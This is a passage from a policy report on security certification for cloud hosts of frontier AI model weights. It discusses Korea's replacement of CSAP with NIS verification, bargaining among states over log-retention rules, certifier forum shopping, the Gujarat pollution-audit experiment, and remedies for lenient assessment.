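South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) was already in use when it came under trade pressure. Hosts needed a CSAP certificate to sell to the country's public bodies. They did not choose a private assessor, because a state agency, KISA, does the assessments, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

The scheme originally required a physically separate network for public-sector customers. Asia Economy's *Google Cloud "Innovation in Public Market with CSAP Mitigation"* reported that foreign companies had about 80% of the private-sector market but could not meet this requirement. In 2023 the government divided the scheme into High, Medium and Low tiers. Only the Low tier allowed "logical" separation, in which software keeps public-sector and private-sector customers apart.

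American and Korean industry both complained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote that making American hosts build a separate architecture just for Korea would be a "technical barrier to trade". Lee reports in *Park Won-gi, CEO of Naver Cloud, "CSAP Reorganization Differs from Global Trends"* that Park, whose company is a large Korean host, said the tiers seemed to diverge from global trends.

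Microsoft and Google nevertheless obtained Low certificates, and Amazon followed, as Asia Economy's *Jungwon Yoon* reported. Amazon's certificate covers its Seoul data centres. Even at this tier, hosts had to keep their operations staff, customer data, backups and administrative functions in Korea, according to *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025), a critical account by the US think tank ITIF.

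The dispute continued despite the certificates. In February 2026, the software industry lobby BSA asked for fewer localisation rules, a wider Low tier and recognition of international certificates. BSA's *Korea* (2026) also warned that making CSAP "voluntary" would change little if buyers still expected it. According to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, the US Trade Representative's 2026 report on trade barriers added a complaint that in May 2025 a Korean ministry had limited bids for AI chips and cloud services to Korean companies.

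On 20 April 2026, the government announced that it would replace CSAP and a separate check by the National Intelligence Service (NIS) with a single NIS verification. It cited the burden of double regulation, according to Asia Economy's *Government Unifies Public Cloud Verification Process*. A note by the law firm Yulchon, *Unification of Public Cloud Security Policy in Korea* (2026), describes this as the abolition of CSAP for public-sector use. By June, the number of foreign infrastructure services listed for public buyers was rising quickly, according to Han's *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장* (2026).

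The NIS then drafted new rules that grade data by sensitivity. The table follows Bang (2026), *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대*.

| Grade | Examples | Where a public body may keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | State secrets, defence, matters of life and safety | A public-private cloud inside a government-controlled facility |
| Sensitive | Personal data, business records, logs, temporary backups | Also a private cloud, on hardware reserved for public bodies |
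| Open | Anything fit for publication | Also a private cloud, with separation by software |

The security rules change only for the middle grade. Its data must stay in Korea, but hosts could run their management systems from abroad, with staff based there, as long as Korea can still carry out its cybersecurity work. They could also use equipment with a foreign Common Criteria certificate and encryption that meets international standards. *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정* (Choi, 2026) attributes the change to the trade conflict with the United States and others and to rising demand for cloud services to run AI.

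Korean hosts say they want everyone to follow the same rules, not to keep foreign companies out. They built separate facilities to satisfy the old rules and may have to pay again to redesign them. They also argue that Korean officials could struggle to investigate a failure that began in a management system abroad, according to Han (2026), in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나*. This is partly a complaint about competition, but the point about investigations is good. Management systems create servers and control accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes one over may be able to copy a disk of model weights even if the disk is in Seoul.

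The relaxation therefore removes some requirements that mainly kept foreigners out and weakens at least one that has a security purpose. The draft still requires separate hardware for sensitive data, the rule most useful against leaks between customers.

An exemption that may matter more for frontier models let public bodies subscribe to commercial generative AI services without any cloud verification, provided the services processed only public information. The host of a frontier model could therefore serve Korean officials without a certificate, however valuable the model's weights are. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect government data, since no secret data is involved. If the public authority in the running example were Korean, its case files would probably count as sensitive, so it could not use the exemption.

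The NIS was still collecting comments in September and plans to apply the rules from the second half of 2027. Existing CSAP certificates will count until they expire.

### Five states agree on a retention period

Negotiations among governments can weaken a requirement even if no company lobbies. Suppose states A to E want a common rule on how long hosts must keep access logs. Their national minimums are 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. Each wants the common figure as close as possible to its own, and each can veto an agreement.

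The veto produces the lowest figure, 3 months, only if the strict states want an agreement more than the lax ones do. State E might accept 3 months because a single certificate would help its hosts sell abroad, while A sees little to gain and refuses anything higher. If every state would move by as much as 12 months to reach a deal, they could settle on any figure from 12 to 15 months. If none would move by more than 6 months, they cannot agree, because A would accept at most 9 months and E would require at least 18.

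Under majority voting, only three states need to agree. If one figure must apply to everyone, the result is 12 months, the middle state's preference, because C, D and E would vote down any lower figure and A, B and C would vote down any higher one.

The result changes again if states may exceed the common floor, because D and E can then support a floor of 12 months without giving up their own rules. The table assumes that under unanimity, A refuses to go above 3 months and the others prefer a weak agreement to none.

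| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Unanimity, one figure for all | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority, one figure for all | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unanimity, common floor | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Majority, common floor | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

A floor set by majority vote gives the longest retention overall. A floor set by unanimity changes nothing in this example, though governments could still announce it as a common standard.

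EUCS looks most like the case in which no side will concede enough to reach a deal. France already had SecNumCloud, and France's opponents could keep buying from American hosts, so neither side needed a deal. EU governments vote on certification schemes by qualified majority, so no single state has a veto, but several together can block a text. France also risked losing SecNumCloud if governments adopted EUCS. If EUCS had been a minimum that states could exceed, France would have had less reason to insist on including its own requirements.

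Bargaining between states can't explain every weak requirement. FedRAMP answers to one government, and its new logging indicators also omit a retention period. Its officials wanted to give providers more freedom, and the same motive may explain the wording of the EUCS draft. The two most detailed texts on weight security, the Diffusion Rule and the SL5 standard, each came from a single body that didn't need other governments' consent. However, a rule made by one government is easier to repeal quickly than one that many states have adopted.

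### A host chooses its authority

The table of retention periods shows where each rule applies, but a host can often choose where to get its certificate. If state E must accept certificates from state A, a host certified in A can keep its logs for 3 months and still serve customers in E. A floor with national additions then protects E's customers only if E can apply its own additions to foreign hosts.

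Economists have studied this choice for other kinds of certificate. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a technology owner who picks a certifier. The certifier examines the technology and may demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users. The next table applies this trade-off, with illustrative figures, to a host that can choose among three authorities.

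| Authority | Chance of passing | Sales if buyers can tell certificates apart | Expected sales | Expected sales if buyers must treat certificates alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | €4 million | €3.8 million | €9.5 million |
| Moderate | 80% | €8 million | €6.4 million | €8 million |
| Strict | 50% | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million |

When buyers know how the authorities' standards differ, the moderate authority is the host's best choice, since a lenient certificate convinces few buyers. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) likewise conclude in *Certifying New Technologies* that a certifying body is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. If a law makes every certificate worth the same €10 million, the host's best choice is the lenient authority. A recognition rule can therefore reduce security even if all three authorities keep their standards unchanged.

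Lerner and Tirole also find that the owners of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers, because users need less persuading. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found support for this prediction in data on real standard-setting bodies. Better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to their sponsors, and these bodies demanded fewer concessions. Frontier models are among the most attractive cloud products. If officials wanted one so much that even a lenient certificate brought in €9 million, the host would expect about €8.6 million from the lenient authority, more than from either of the others, and would choose that authority even without a recognition rule.

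In Lerner and Tirole's model, friendly certification isn't necessarily bad, and some kinds of regulation make outcomes worse. But their model accounts for the interests of the technology's owner and its users. Stolen weights can also harm third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack that uses the stolen AI model. Certification that suits the host and its customers may therefore be too lenient to protect others.

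None of the cloud cases documents a host that moved to a more lenient authority, partly because the European schemes have issued no certificates. FedRAMP has a related weakness, because one agency's assessment counts as adequate for the others. Governments in Common Criteria limited the problem in 2014 by narrowing what they had to accept from one another. The Diffusion Rule and the SL5 standard didn't involve a choice between authorities, so mutual recognition can't explain what happened to them.

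Recognition can also raise standards. Suppose an evaluation costs €300,000 and each of the five states accepts any certificate that meets its own minimum but, unlike in the earlier example, doesn't have to accept weaker ones. A certificate for keeping logs for 3 months is valid only in A, but one for 24 months is valid in all five. A host that wants to sell everywhere can pay €300,000 for a single evaluation in E, the strictest state, instead of €1.5 million for five. It will choose E unless storing the extra logs costs more than the €1.2 million it saves.

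Recognition may also benefit small countries that have no experts who can judge defences against an intelligence service. They can rely on the few countries that have such experts, as in the European agreement on smart cards. Korea's acceptance of foreign Common Criteria certificates could have the same effect for key-storage modules, provided that officials read each certificate's assumptions.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

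Even with one strict authority, a host may be able to choose a lenient assessor. The best evidence comes from industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers randomly selected about half of 473 factories, and the state's regulator changed how auditors worked for that half.

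The other factories kept the existing system, in which each one hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors paid so little often could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

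For the factories in the trial group, Duflo and colleagues changed four things.

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at an average of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

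Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, often with a figure just under it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors. Factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

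Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

I would expect the basic incentive to carry over to cloud audits, because hosts also choose and pay most assessors.

Other features of the trial are harder to reproduce. A second visitor can repeat a pollution reading. An assessor could likewise re-measure how fast data leaves a machine, or check whether an expired account still works, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether logs are "adequate". Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but there may be only a handful of firms able to judge defences against a state-level attacker.

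The regulator in Gujarat also used its powers, taking 4,269 recorded actions against factories in the study from 2008 to 2011. These ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off their electricity, so factories had reason to fear an honest report. In the GCC High case, by contrast, FedRAMP approved the service despite its own reviewers' doubts. More honest assessors would help less where officials feel unable to act on the assessors' findings.

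### Which remedies would help?

Assigning assessors at random and paying them centrally have the best evidence behind them, at least as part of a package. An authority could keep a list of qualified assessors, draw one at random for each host, and pay it from a levy on all certified hosts. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would instead ban fees that depend on the result and make hosts change auditors, with a ten-year gap before an auditor could return. That gap is much stricter than Gujarat's three-year limit, but the host would still choose each new auditor. If the list of assessors is short, some draws would produce a conflict of interest, so a host should be able to object for stated reasons. The authority should also vet the assessors' staff, because each new team learns how the host protects the model weights.

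Re-checks would be fairly cheap for AI hosting because there are so few hosts. If a scheme covered 15 AI hosting services, repeating 20% of the assessments would mean three re-checks a year. ENISA's draft minimum of 5% would mean fewer than one, and because it applies to cloud services in general, the sample might include no AI hosts in a given year. The second team should arrive unannounced and concentrate on requirements with a clear answer, such as the outflow limit or two-person approval of exports, which are also the only requirements for which accuracy bonuses make sense.

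Governments could also limit recognition to named requirements. State E might accept A's findings on guards, locks and encryption but check log retention itself. If that check cost €30,000, the host would still save most of the €300,000 that a full evaluation would cost. Common Criteria's shared profiles already work roughly like this. But writing the list of requirements can take years.

National additions let strict states keep their rules without delaying the others. They can also disguise protectionism. American companies alleged this in Korea and in the EUCS dispute. A state could answer that charge by naming the threat each addition counters and applying the addition equally to domestic hosts. Additions are less burdensome if they change a figure in a common requirement, such as 24 months instead of 12, because one assessment can then cover both the common and national versions.

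Publishing failures would stop a host from quietly trying another assessor. But it can backfire when sellers may choose between a demanding certificate and a basic one, as Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) show in *Fear of Rejection?*. Suppose buyers pay €10 million to a host they know is excellent, €4 million to one they know is only acceptable, and €7 million if they can't tell. Half the hosts are excellent, but none knows in advance whether it is one of them.

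If failures are secret, every host tries the demanding certificate first. Half succeed and earn €10 million. The others get the basic certificate later, but buyers guess why and pay only €4 million, which is worth €3.6 million after the delay, so hosts earn €6.8 million on average. If failures are public, a host that goes straight for the basic certificate can show that it has never failed, so it earns €7 million. No host then attempts the demanding certificate. Farhi and colleagues find that compulsory disclosure never leaves sellers worse off in their model, but it doesn't always help buyers and can reduce investment in quality.

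This problem largely disappears if a law requires the demanding certificate, because the host can't fall back on the basic one. Publication is therefore a better remedy for compulsory schemes than for voluntary ones. The authority could also give the host time to correct the fault before publishing, and leave out details that would help an attacker.

Expiry dates help when they put the burden of acting on whoever wants lenient treatment to continue. Korea could let its exemption for generative AI lapse after two years unless officials renew it, and governments could do the same with recognition agreements. Certificates should expire too, though officials may extend one to avoid interrupting a service, so the authority needs to start the new assessment well before the date. The requirements themselves should not expire, because their opponents would then only have to delay a renewal, and the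 people who benefit from secure weights are the least likely to notice the date approaching.
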